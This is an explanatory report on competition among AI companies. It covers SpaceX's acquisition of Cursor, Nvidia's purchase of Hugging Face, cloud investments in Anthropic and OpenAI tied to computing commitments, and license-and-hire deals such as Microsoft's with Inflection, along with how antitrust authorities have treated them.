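Cursor is a program for writing code with the help of AI models from several companies. In April 2026, SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership that gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX exercised the option in June and closed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to roughly $4 billion in a year, according to AI Central's newsletter post *Access Revoked*, so SpaceX was not rescuing a failing company.

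The two businesses were complementary because SpaceX had data centres and the Grok models, while Cursor had developers who might use both. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July.

By buying Cursor, SpaceX also kept it from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell their own coding tools. The April option is the best hint that SpaceX wanted to block rivals, because it probably discouraged other bidders for months. But companies also commonly use options to try out a partnership before paying the full price.

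OpenAI, a supplier to Cursor, was the first to try to cut anyone off. On 28 August, it announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI did not mention competition as a reason, although it competes with SpaceX in both models and coding tools.

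Losing access to OpenAI's models would have done Cursor limited damage. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said they handled about 5 percent of its user traffic. Developers could also have used the models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic, whose Claude models served a large share of Cursor's use, promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor.

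OpenAI did not cut off access. It extended access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The program, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model, under stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

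OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular outlet for its models while trying to raise revenue before a stock-market listing. SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion.

SpaceX has therefore gained little by keeping Cursor from its competitors, whose models Cursor still offers. Removing those models would make Cursor less attractive to developers. A buyer also risks losing suppliers it wants to keep. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was considering buying Windsurf, according to AI Central. Such reactions make it riskier to buy a company preemptively if its product relies on rivals' models.

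### Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million AI models and has more than 18 million users. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). That implies revenue of around $150 million a year. About $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's investors, and up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares is meant to retain employees, according to KSL. Because at most 8 percent of the price is tied to employees staying, Nvidia is mainly buying a platform, and talent hoarding explains little of the deal.

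Hugging Face's platform is useful to Nvidia. Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips, but companies that download open models and run them themselves need chips too, so more open models could bring Nvidia many smaller customers. The platform may also show Nvidia which models and tools developers choose.

Keeping Hugging Face from rivals could matter even if Nvidia leaves the platform open to everyone. Amazon and AMD, which both make competing chips, had already invested in Hugging Face. If either of them or Google had bought it, the new owner could have made its own chips the easiest choice on the platform, a risk that Nvidia's purchase removes.

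Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that developers would remain free to choose their models, clouds and chips, and would not have to use Nvidia's computing (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because a platform that worked well only with its chips would lose some of the users who make it valuable. Smaller favours, such as faster technical support for Nvidia chips, would be harder to detect and could still influence developers' choices.

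The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point" for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. It has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too. The inquiries are not findings of wrongdoing and may lead to no action.

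There is some evidence against a preemptive motive in Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company approached Nvidia during the summer because it needed more resources and scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. A year earlier, he had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). Nvidia does not seem to have rushed to buy Hugging Face before others noticed it. Still, an approach by the seller can prompt a preemptive purchase, because the seller may go to a rival if the buyer declines.

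### What data would show preemption

The most direct evidence that a company bought another to keep it from a rival would be the valuations its executives prepared before the deal. A preemptive buyer's figures should include the profit it expected to lose if a named rival bought the company instead. If the purchase was worth its price without that item, preemption was at most an additional motive. Competition authorities can demand these valuations when they investigate a deal, but outsiders rarely see them.

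Outsiders could infer a buyer's motive from what it does when a likely rival bidder drops out, for instance because an authority bars the rival from making acquisitions. A company that wanted the startup for its own use would still value it about as much, though it might pay less because there is less competition. If the company was buying mainly to keep the startup from that rival, it should lose interest. Whether it abandons the purchase is therefore better evidence of its motive than whether the price falls.

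Employment records could help identify talent hoarding. A team hired mainly to keep it from a rival should contribute less than similar teams recruited for a particular project, and the buyer should be more likely to let it go once the rival cuts back hiring. Researchers would need to compare the team with ordinary recruits and with staff from acquisitions where no rival was interested, because people from startups tend to leave large companies anyway. They could also use the records to test Benkert and colleagues' prediction that purchases by a dominant firm are more likely to involve hoarding.

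When a company that supplies several rivals is sold, the relevant data are the terms on which those rivals can use its product before and after the sale. For Grok Build, these are how quickly it offers new OpenAI and Anthropic models and whether they cost users more than Grok for similar work. For Hugging Face, they are how soon and how well new models run on AMD, Google and Amazon chips. Worse access for rivals after the sale would show that the buyer was using the company against them, though it could have decided to do so only after the purchase.

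## Minority stakes tied to cloud spending

Cloud companies compete for OpenAI and Anthropic mostly through deals that pair a minority stake with a commitment to buy computing from the investor. Critics call these deals circular, and whether the criticism is fair depends on who ends up paying the cloud bill.

### One deal, step by step

In April 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic at once, and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain commercial milestones. It had already invested $8 billion. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The money moves in this order:

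1. Amazon pays Anthropic $5 billion.
2. Anthropic rents chips from AWS to train Claude and run it for customers.
3. Customers pay for Claude. Anthropic pays AWS out of that income and, where it falls short, out of investors' money.
4. Amazon builds more data centres, partly to supply Anthropic.
5. If Anthropic reaches the milestones, Amazon invests more.

Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's services through April 2036, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. It must pay for any shortfall, so if it used only $90 billion of services by 2036, it would still owe Amazon $20 billion.

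Amazon also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic has reached. NDTV Profit does not say whether the financing is part of the $20 billion.

### What Amazon gets

Spread evenly over ten years, the $110 billion contract is worth $11 billion a year, about 6 percent of AWS's current annual revenue of $184 billion. AWS earned about 39 cents of operating profit per dollar of sales in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026). At that margin, Amazon would make about $43 billion in profit from the contract. The real figure is probably lower, because large customers negotiate discounts. FTC staff found that some AI developers got much bigger discounts from their cloud partners than certain publicly advertised discounts.

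Amazon also gets a large user for its Trainium chips. Engineers at the two companies talk almost daily, and Anthropic's experience training Claude influences the design of the next chips. Other customers may find it easier to trust a chip that a leading developer already uses. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

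The biggest gain so far is in the value of Amazon's stake. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by 2026, and its holding was worth about $190 billion at the end of June, according to Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר* (2026). Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of about $53.4 billion for the second quarter alone, mostly from Anthropic. These gains are unrealized, but they are several times what Amazon could plausibly earn from the cloud contract.

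Much of Amazon's investment in Anthropic was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. Such non-cash charges made up $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

Amazon gets little formal control in return. Its shares carry no votes, and it has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board. Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the listing, according to a prospectus amended in November and reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Converting all its notes would raise that to 23.8 percent, but Amazon chose to keep a contractual limit on its ownership. NDTV Profit reports that the limit is 12 percent,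 and neither article explains how Amazon could then own 14.7 percent.

### How the other deals compare

Amazon made a larger deal with OpenAI in February 2026. It agreed to invest $50 billion, with $15 billion paid at once and the rest when certain conditions, which it did not name, were met. OpenAI promised to spend $100 billion on AWS on top of an existing $38 billion contract, a commitment that includes about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for building and managing AI agents at work.

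Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024, according to press reports that the FTC staff cite. In late 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business. OpenAI said at the time that it would spend $250 billion on Azure, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, and no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Under the earlier terms, they would have ended once the companies agreed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Particle News, an aggregator and so a weaker source, reports a 20 percent share and a $38 billion cap.

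In April 2026, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in cash in Anthropic at a $350 billion valuation, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Google had already invested more than $3 billion, according to Miami Herald's *Alphabet to invest $40 billion in thriving AI company*. Anthropic has promised to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), or $111 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes.

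| Investor and developer | Cash | Compute commitment | Exclusivity | Control rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic | $13bn paid, up to $20bn more | At least $110bn through April 2036 | None; AWS is the main provider, not the only one | No votes, no board seat |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $15bn at once, $35bn on conditions | $138bn in total | AWS is the only outside cloud for Frontier | None announced |
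| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13.75bn by October 2024 | $250bn | Products normally appear first on Azure | Large shareholding; gave up its board observer in 2024 |
| Google, Anthropic | Over $3bn before April 2026, then $10bn, up to $30bn more | $111bn to $114.5bn | None; Anthropic uses other clouds | No votes |

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google's later payments depend on Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's depend on computing capacity. Google therefore pays more once customers have shown they want Claude. Amazon's condition is weaker evidence of demand, since Anthropic can take on more capacity before it has customers to use it. Anthropic blacked out the exact targets in the published contracts.

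### Why rivals own parts of the same developer

A cloud company gains little by insisting on exclusivity when a developer needs more chips than any one company can deliver. Anthropic has contracts for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Amazon and, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026), another 5 gigawatts with Google. If Google had refused to supply Anthropic to protect its Gemini models, Anthropic could have gone to Microsoft, and Google would have lost the cloud revenue while still having to compete with Anthropic.

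Developers also have good reason to want several suppliers. A developer that can move work between clouds can bargain over price and is less affected by a delay at one data centre.

Microsoft's shares fell by about 3 percent on the news that its exclusive license to OpenAI's technology had ended, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. A single day's share prices are weak evidence, but they fit the view that exclusivity was still valuable to Microsoft and that its end gave rivals an opportunity.

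Chip companies are also buying stakes. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in the private sale alongside Anthropic's listing, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion. Google's purchase reduces the amount of convertible notes Anthropic can still sell to Google.

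### Whether shared stakes soften the rivalry

A company that owns part of a competitor loses less when a customer switches to that competitor. Suppose a customer worth $10 million in profit to either seller leaves Gemini for Claude. Google loses $10 million, but it owns 13.7 percent of Anthropic, so about $1.4 million of Anthropic's extra profit belongs to Google. If Anthropic also runs the work on Google's chips and Google earns $3 million from that, Google's loss shrinks to $5.6 million, so it would still rather keep the customer.

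Stakes do even less to reduce competition between the cloud companies themselves. If Anthropic moves $1 billion of work from Amazon to Google, Anthropic's value may hardly change, so Amazon's shares don't make up for the lost revenue. Amazon and Google have as much reason to compete for Anthropic's business as they would if neither owned a stake in it.

The FTC staff found evidence of both effects. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for generative AI twice, once through the partner and once through their own models. Another company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. This evidence comes from documents dated 2024 or earlier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all since released their own models, so any restraint on developing them has probably weakened.

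The investments also give developers more resources to compete with each other. In early April 2026, OpenAI told its shareholders that it expected to have 30 gigawatts of computing power by 2030 and presented this as an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios. Later that month, Amazon and Google announced new commitments to Anthropic. Without such backing, Anthropic would have found it much harder to keep up. Anthropic also has revenue targets from Google, which give it another reason to grow quickly.

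An opinion article in Financial Express argues the opposite, that competition is giving way to alliances that work much like mergers between suppliers and their customers. It says independent model companies cannot match these alliances' chips and capital. That worry is reasonable for new entrants but applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, since each now deals with all three big cloud companies.

On balance, shared stakes probably soften competition a little between a cloud company's own models and those of the developer it partly owns. They intensify competition among the developers and leave competition for the developers' cloud spending about the same. Nobody seems to have measured these effects.

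### What the FTC staff found

In a January 2025 report based on the companies' internal documents, FTC staff found that investment and cloud spending were more closely linked than the companies had suggested. One company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the two. But a cloud company put the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first in an internal list of reasons for its partnership.

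Control rights differed between the partnerships. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Another in effect barred the developer from releasing a new model to its own customers before the model was available on the partner's cloud.

Besides the cloud companies' access to sensitive information, the staff said to watch whether other developers find it harder to get chips and engineers, and whether contracts and technical differences make it costly for a developer to change clouds.

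Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, said in the agency's press release that the partnerships could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". FTC staff were more cautious in their report, which they said was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

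The report did not order the companies to change anything. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control.

Since then, developers have become freer to add new clouds, but leaving an old one has become more expensive. Anthropic's early commitment to Amazon was $4 billion or more, according to press reports cited by FTC staff, and its current commitment is at least 27 times as large.

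### When circular financing inflates demand

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that has no customers. The developer spends it all on the investor's cloud services, which cost the investor $6 billion to provide. The cloud company can report $10 billion in revenue and $4 billion in profit, although no outsider has paid anything. It has $6 billion less cash and owns shares in a company without customers. If it then builds more data centres because revenue is rising, it is responding to demand that its own investment inflated.

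Now suppose customers pay the developer $30 billion, and its cloud bill is $20 billion. The developer could pay the bill from its sales, so the investment mainly helps it expand sooner. This is ordinary supplier finance, as when a tractor maker lends a farmer the price of a tractor and the farmer repays the loan from the harvest.

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is the clearest example of supplier finance in these deals. Broadcom agreed to accept rent for AI chips in notes instead of cash, up to $42 billion, according to Rijo. The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. Every $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.31 billion if left unpaid for three years. Anthropic can use the chips now but must earn enough from them to justify the high interest.

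The early cloud deals came closer to the first example. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by January 2025, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, so Google's money could have covered most of the bill. The newer spending commitments are much larger than the investments. Even if Amazon invests another $20 billion in Anthropic, its total of $33 billion would cover only 30 percent of the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend. Amazon's $50 billion would cover 36 percent of OpenAI's contract with AWS.

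Customers or other investors must pay the rest, and it matters which. In 2025, investors had to cover part of Anthropic's computing bill, but in the first half of 2026 the company's revenue was almost twice what it spent on computing. At the end of June it still had $112.4 billion in cash, equal to 80 percent of all the money it had raised, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Most of the investors' money had therefore not gone back to the cloud companies.

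Anthropic has a fairly large number of customers. No customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest made up about a quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Some of this revenue is probably circular, since Amazon uses Claude in its own products.

The charge of circular financing is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. OpenAI has promised Amazon and Microsoft about $388 billion, and its losses grew in the second quarter, while Anthropic made a small operating profit, according to Mint.

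A cloud company also has some protection if a developer fails. One cloud company told the FTC that it could resell the computing capacity it had built for its partner or use it internally. That works while other customers are waiting for capacity, as they are now. In a general slump, the cloud company could lose the developer and the replacement customers at the same time.

Anthropic therefore pays its current bills with money from customers, but it will need growth to pay its future ones. It has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and about half falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That is roughly $100 billion a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in its third quarter, a pace of about $67 billion a year. If sales stayed at that level, it would have to draw on its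 reserves or ask investors, perhaps including the same cloud companies, to pay the difference.

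## Hiring the team and licensing the technology instead of buying the company

When a startup is small enough to buy, a cloud company can either buy it outright or license its technology and hire its team. Licensing and hiring is usually faster because the companies do not submit the deal for merger review, in which competition authorities check whether a purchase would harm competition. Lawyers disagree about whether US law lets the companies skip this review.

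### How the deal works

A typical license-and-hire deal has four parts:

1. The buyer takes a license to the startup's technology. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the startup may license the same technology to others.
2. The buyer offers jobs to the founders and key staff, who resign from the startup.
3. The buyer pays the startup a large sum, and the startup uses much of it to repay its investors.
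4. The startup carries on under new managers, often in a different business.

Other possible licensees are at a disadvantage to the buyer, which also hires the engineers. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) points out that the license is worth much less without the engineers who understand the technology. "Pracquisition" is Hutchinson's own term for these deals, short for "practically an acquisition".

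In the older acquihire, the buyer purchases the whole company to get its staff, so all shareholders benefit alike, including investors and employees the buyer doesn't want to hire. Hutchinson cites a 2013 law article by John Coyle and Gregg Polsky to explain why this form was popular. Founders gained more prestige from selling a startup than from quitting it, and they wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. The engineers could also report what they received for their shares as capital gains instead of pay.

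A license-and-hire deal divides the money differently from a purchase. Suppose a founder owns 20 percent of a startup that a buyer would purchase for $1 billion. In a purchase, the founder gets $200 million and the other shareholders get $800 million. Suppose instead that the buyer pays $500 million for a license, the startup passes all of it on to shareholders, and the buyer hires the founder for $250 million in pay. The founder then gets $350 million and the other shareholders get $400 million. Compared with a purchase, the buyer saves $250 million and the founder gains $150 million, both at the other shareholders' expense.

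Those shareholders could sue the founder and the board for agreeing to such terms. Hutchinson sees the license fee mainly as a way to prevent these lawsuits, since it gives investors something and lets the board describe the deal as an ordinary sale of rights.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan, a leading researcher there, started Inflection AI in 2022. Their chatbot, Pi, offered friendly conversation and advice and soon had more than a million users. Inflection raised over $1.5 billion, and investors valued it at more than $4 billion. In March 2024 Suleyman announced he was leaving to run a new division, Microsoft AI. Simonyan and nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees went with him, as Fridman recounts in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, a 2026 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review.

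Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million. Of this, $620 million was for a non-exclusive license and $30 million was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Neither company notified the US authorities of a merger.

It is unclear exactly how much the investors got back. Hutchinson quotes the analyst Kenn So's estimate that investors in the first funding round would get back 1.5 times their $225 million, and those in the second round 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. The total would be almost $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft paid. Either Inflection had other money to distribute or these multiples did not apply to everyone. Even a 10 percent gain would have disappointed people who had hoped that Inflection might one day be worth $1 trillion.

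Inflection appointed new managers and began selling its technology to businesses. Microsoft combined its consumer AI work in the division that Suleyman now ran. Inflection had stopped competing in the consumer chatbot market, and its former team was working for Microsoft.

### What happened to the companies left behind

Amazon and Google made similar deals within five months. Fridman and Hutchinson report these terms:

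| Deal in 2024 | Payment | Who moved | Reported return to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March | $650m | Nearly all of 70 employees | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
| Amazon and Adept, June | Undisclosed | Founders and nearly two-thirds of employees | Their money back |
| Google and Character.AI, August | $2.7bn | Founders and 30 employees | 2.5 times their money |
| Amazon and Covariant, August | $380m | Founders and about a quarter of employees | Not reported |

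Adept, which had raised $414 million to build AI models, continued under new management. Character.AI kept its app for chatting with invented characters. Google staff told the Wall Street Journal that they did not know what Google would do with the technology it had licensed, which suggests that it was paying mainly for people such as co-founder Noam Shazeer. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported a whistleblower's claim that Amazon's deal with Covariant, which makes AI for robots, had left it a "zombie" startup.

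Employees the buyer does not hire often do worst. Fridman notes that their shares can become worthless, and quotes a venture capitalist who compared the remaining company to a "ghost ship". Late investors also tend to do badly, because they bought shares near the startup's peak value. Fridman argues that both groups will learn from this. If engineers expect the founders to leave without them, a startup must offer higher pay or attract them in other ways, and fewer startups may grow into serious competitors. She cites no study that has measured this effect on AI startups, and the sums investors have put into AI since 2024 suggest that any effect on funding has been small so far.

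Groq shows that a company can remain active after such a deal. It designs chips for running AI models, and in December 2025 it gave Nvidia a non-exclusive license to its technology. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its chief operating officer, Sunny Madra, joined Nvidia. Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced that it was raising $350 million, partly from Nvidia, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. But Groq may no longer be able to challenge Nvidia in chip design as it once hoped to, and Nvidia's part in the funding gives it another reason not to compete with Nvidia directly.

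### Why rivalry favours the faster form

In the United States, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before a large purchase of shares or assets, then wait up to 30 days before closing. If the authorities want to look more closely, they send a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait. Significant investigations take nearly a year on average, according to a 2022 article by the law professor Samuel Weinstein that Hutchinson cites.

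The review may also end in a refusal. In 2020 the publisher Penguin Random House agreed to buy its competitor Simon & Schuster for $2.2 billion. A court blocked the purchase almost two years later, and Penguin Random House had to pay the seller $200 million.

A successful acquisition can take about a year to close. Google agreed in March 2025 to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32 billion, its largest recent purchase, and closed the deal in March 2026. Nvidia announced a product that used Groq's technology about three months after signing a licensing deal with the company. CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* gives the deal's value as $17 billion, while earlier press reports gave it as $20 billion.

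These two periods aren't directly comparable, because announcing a product is easier than completing a purchase. Google also needed approval outside the United States because Wiz had customers in many countries. Nvidia's own purchase of Hugging Face is a closer comparison. Nvidia expects to wait roughly four to ten months before it can close the deal, and the two must remain separate companies until then.

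Such a wait matters more in a close race. Suppose a startup's technology would earn its buyer $50 million a month until a rival catches up in 18 months, and the deal costs $500 million. If a full purchase takes 12 months to close, the buyer earns $300 million over the remaining six months and loses $200 million on the deal. If a license-and-hire deal takes one month, the buyer earns $850 million, for a profit of $350 million.

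If the rival needed five years, the buyer could wait a year for a full purchase and still earn $2.4 billion. Waiting costs the buyer $550 million in either case, but the full purchase loses money only when the race is close. Competitors can also recruit the startup's engineers during a long review, and then the buyer pays for a company without the people it wanted.

Speed may not be the only motive. A buyer that leaves the company behind also avoids its debts, unwanted products and most of its legal troubles. These advantages would exist even if merger review were instant, so faster review would probably reduce the number of license-and-hire deals without ending them. The Justice Department took a step toward faster review on 23 July 2026. Under a revived procedure, companies that receive a second request can first send a smaller set of important documents, and the department may close the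 case after reading them, according to The Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026).

### Whether a team's know-how is an asset

In most license-and-hire deals the buyer gets no shares, so the notice law applies only if the buyer acquires assets. The authorities usually count tangible property, such as land and machinery, as assets, and there is little case law on anything else. Fridman argues that an AI startup's most valuable asset is its know-how, which employees take with them when they join the buyer.

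Her main evidence comes from mergers that the authorities allowed on condition that the companies sell part of the business. The orders in these cases list know-how and business information among the assets to sell. The order in a 2019 case involving US Foods defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees, contractors, and representatives". Fridman reasons that if one company can sell such knowledge, another can acquire it.

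The comparison is imperfect because a company that sells know-how under an order controls the know-how, documents and contracts it hands over. Inflection controlled its trade secrets, but it could not stop its engineers from taking their skill and experience elsewhere. Fridman acknowledges that no order has counted employees themselves as assets.

Drug patents are a second precedent. The FTC requires notice when a drug company acquires exclusive rights under a patent, even if the seller may still manufacture the drug for the buyer. A federal appeals court upheld that rule in 2015 and allowed the FTC to limit it to one industry. But the court relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a similar rule for AI would be harder to defend in court. AI licenses are also usually non-exclusive, so a rule covering only exclusive rights would miss most of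 them. And if the FTC counted only license payments, Microsoft could have attributed more of the $650 million to the promise not to sue.

Fridman therefore wants the authorities to look at the whole transaction. An FTC rule already lets them disregard a deal's form if the parties chose it to avoid giving notice. They used the rule against Canon and Toshiba, which paid $5 million in 2019 to settle a case over the sale of a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba had sold Canon a single non-voting share in the subsidiary for $6 billion. It sold all the voting shares for $900 to a company created to hold the subsidiary until Canon could take control. That case was easier than Inflection's because Canon was clearly buying a company. The rule helps against a license-and-hire deal only if a court first agrees that the buyer acquired an asset.

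The size of the payments is perhaps the best practical argument that buyers receive more than a license. Fridman compares them with deals for AI training data, which cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year, and with drug licenses, for which the highest upfront fee as of 2018 was $240 million. These are only rough comparisons for software, but Google paid $2.7 billion to Character.AI, a startup last valued at about $1 billion, without getting exclusive rights or ownership.

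### The case against review

Hiring people away with better offers is normally a form of competition, and it benefits the people hired. Nvidia used this idea to defend the Groq deal, saying the law protects "the fundamental rights of inventors and workers to pursue their dreams". Engineers are free to leave an employer, and a rule that made them wait for government approval would limit that freedom.

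Fridman replies that she would not require notice for hiring alone, and that a review becomes appropriate when the buyer also makes a large payment to the startup. This answers the objection about workers, but it lets buyers avoid the rule by not paying the startup. Microsoft could have hired Inflection's staff and paid Inflection nothing. Investors would then have had no payout, and the employees who stayed would have been worse off. The threat of lawsuits, and a founder's wish to raise money from the same investors again, might prevent some such deals, but nobody knows how many.

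A second objection, which Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, is that the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. The authorities would have to show that a deal worked like a merger even though the startup remained independent. Groq's continuing business makes that harder.

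Companies also need to know in advance which deals require notice. Fridman proposes that the authorities consider the payment, the share of staff who move, and whether the buyer takes over the startup's earlier business. Inflection would be an easy case because it received $650 million, lost nearly all its staff and left the consumer market to Microsoft. Covariant received $380 million but kept about three-quarters of its employees. Nvidia paid Groq at least $17 billion, but Groq still has a cloud business. Fridman leaves the exact thresholds to the authorities, so companies in cases like Covariant's and Groq's cannot yet tell from her test whether to file.

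Even a deal that requires notice may be harmless. Fridman describes the startups in these deals as successful and Inflection as a rising star, but Adept's investors only got their money back. If several companies had wanted to buy Adept, its investors could probably have gotten more. When a startup has poor prospects, the deal removes only a weak competitor and may put its engineers to better use, unless the buyer is hoarding talent.

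Fridman accepts that many of the deals might pass a review, but she argues that the authorities should decide before the teams merge, because separating them later is very difficult. That is a good argument for requiring notice of deals like Inflection's, in which almost the whole business moves. It is weaker when a buyer hires only a few people, because requiring notice would delay every such deal when only some threaten competition.

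### What the authorities have done

European authorities were the first to say that such a deal can be a merger. Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The Commission concluded that it was a merger in substance, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position and Inflection had announced a change of business. The countries then withdrew their requests because the deal was below the size thresholds, and the Commission closed the case in September 2024. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger but could not review it because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

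Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went further and assessed the effects. It found that Microsoft had in substance acquired at least part of Inflection, but cleared the deal because it was unlikely to reduce competition substantially in Britain. The decision supports Fridman on the legal form and weakens the claim that the best-known license-and-hire deal did serious harm, although the effects in the United States could be larger.

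The Commission is still watching for deals in which skilled AI staff take a company's market position with them to a new employer, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The law firm expects the EU's new merger guidelines to allow closer scrutiny of deals that remove a young competitor. The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* describes the same guidelines as more favourable to large European mergers. The Commission was about to adopt them in early December 2026. The guidelines could have both effects because they give officials more discretion. But they concern how the Commission judges deals it has the power to review, and the Inflection case ended because it lacked that power.

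In the United States, the FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft and Inflection in June 2024 and later made inquiries about Amazon and Adept. Hutchinson says both appear to have stalled since the change of president in January 2025. The FTC had published no findings on Inflection by May 2026.

Andrew Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, nevertheless said in an interview on 16 January 2026 that the agency was examining whether companies must report these deals or had designed them to avoid reporting. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, called the deals "de facto mergers" in a letter to both authorities and asked for investigations, including one into Groq.

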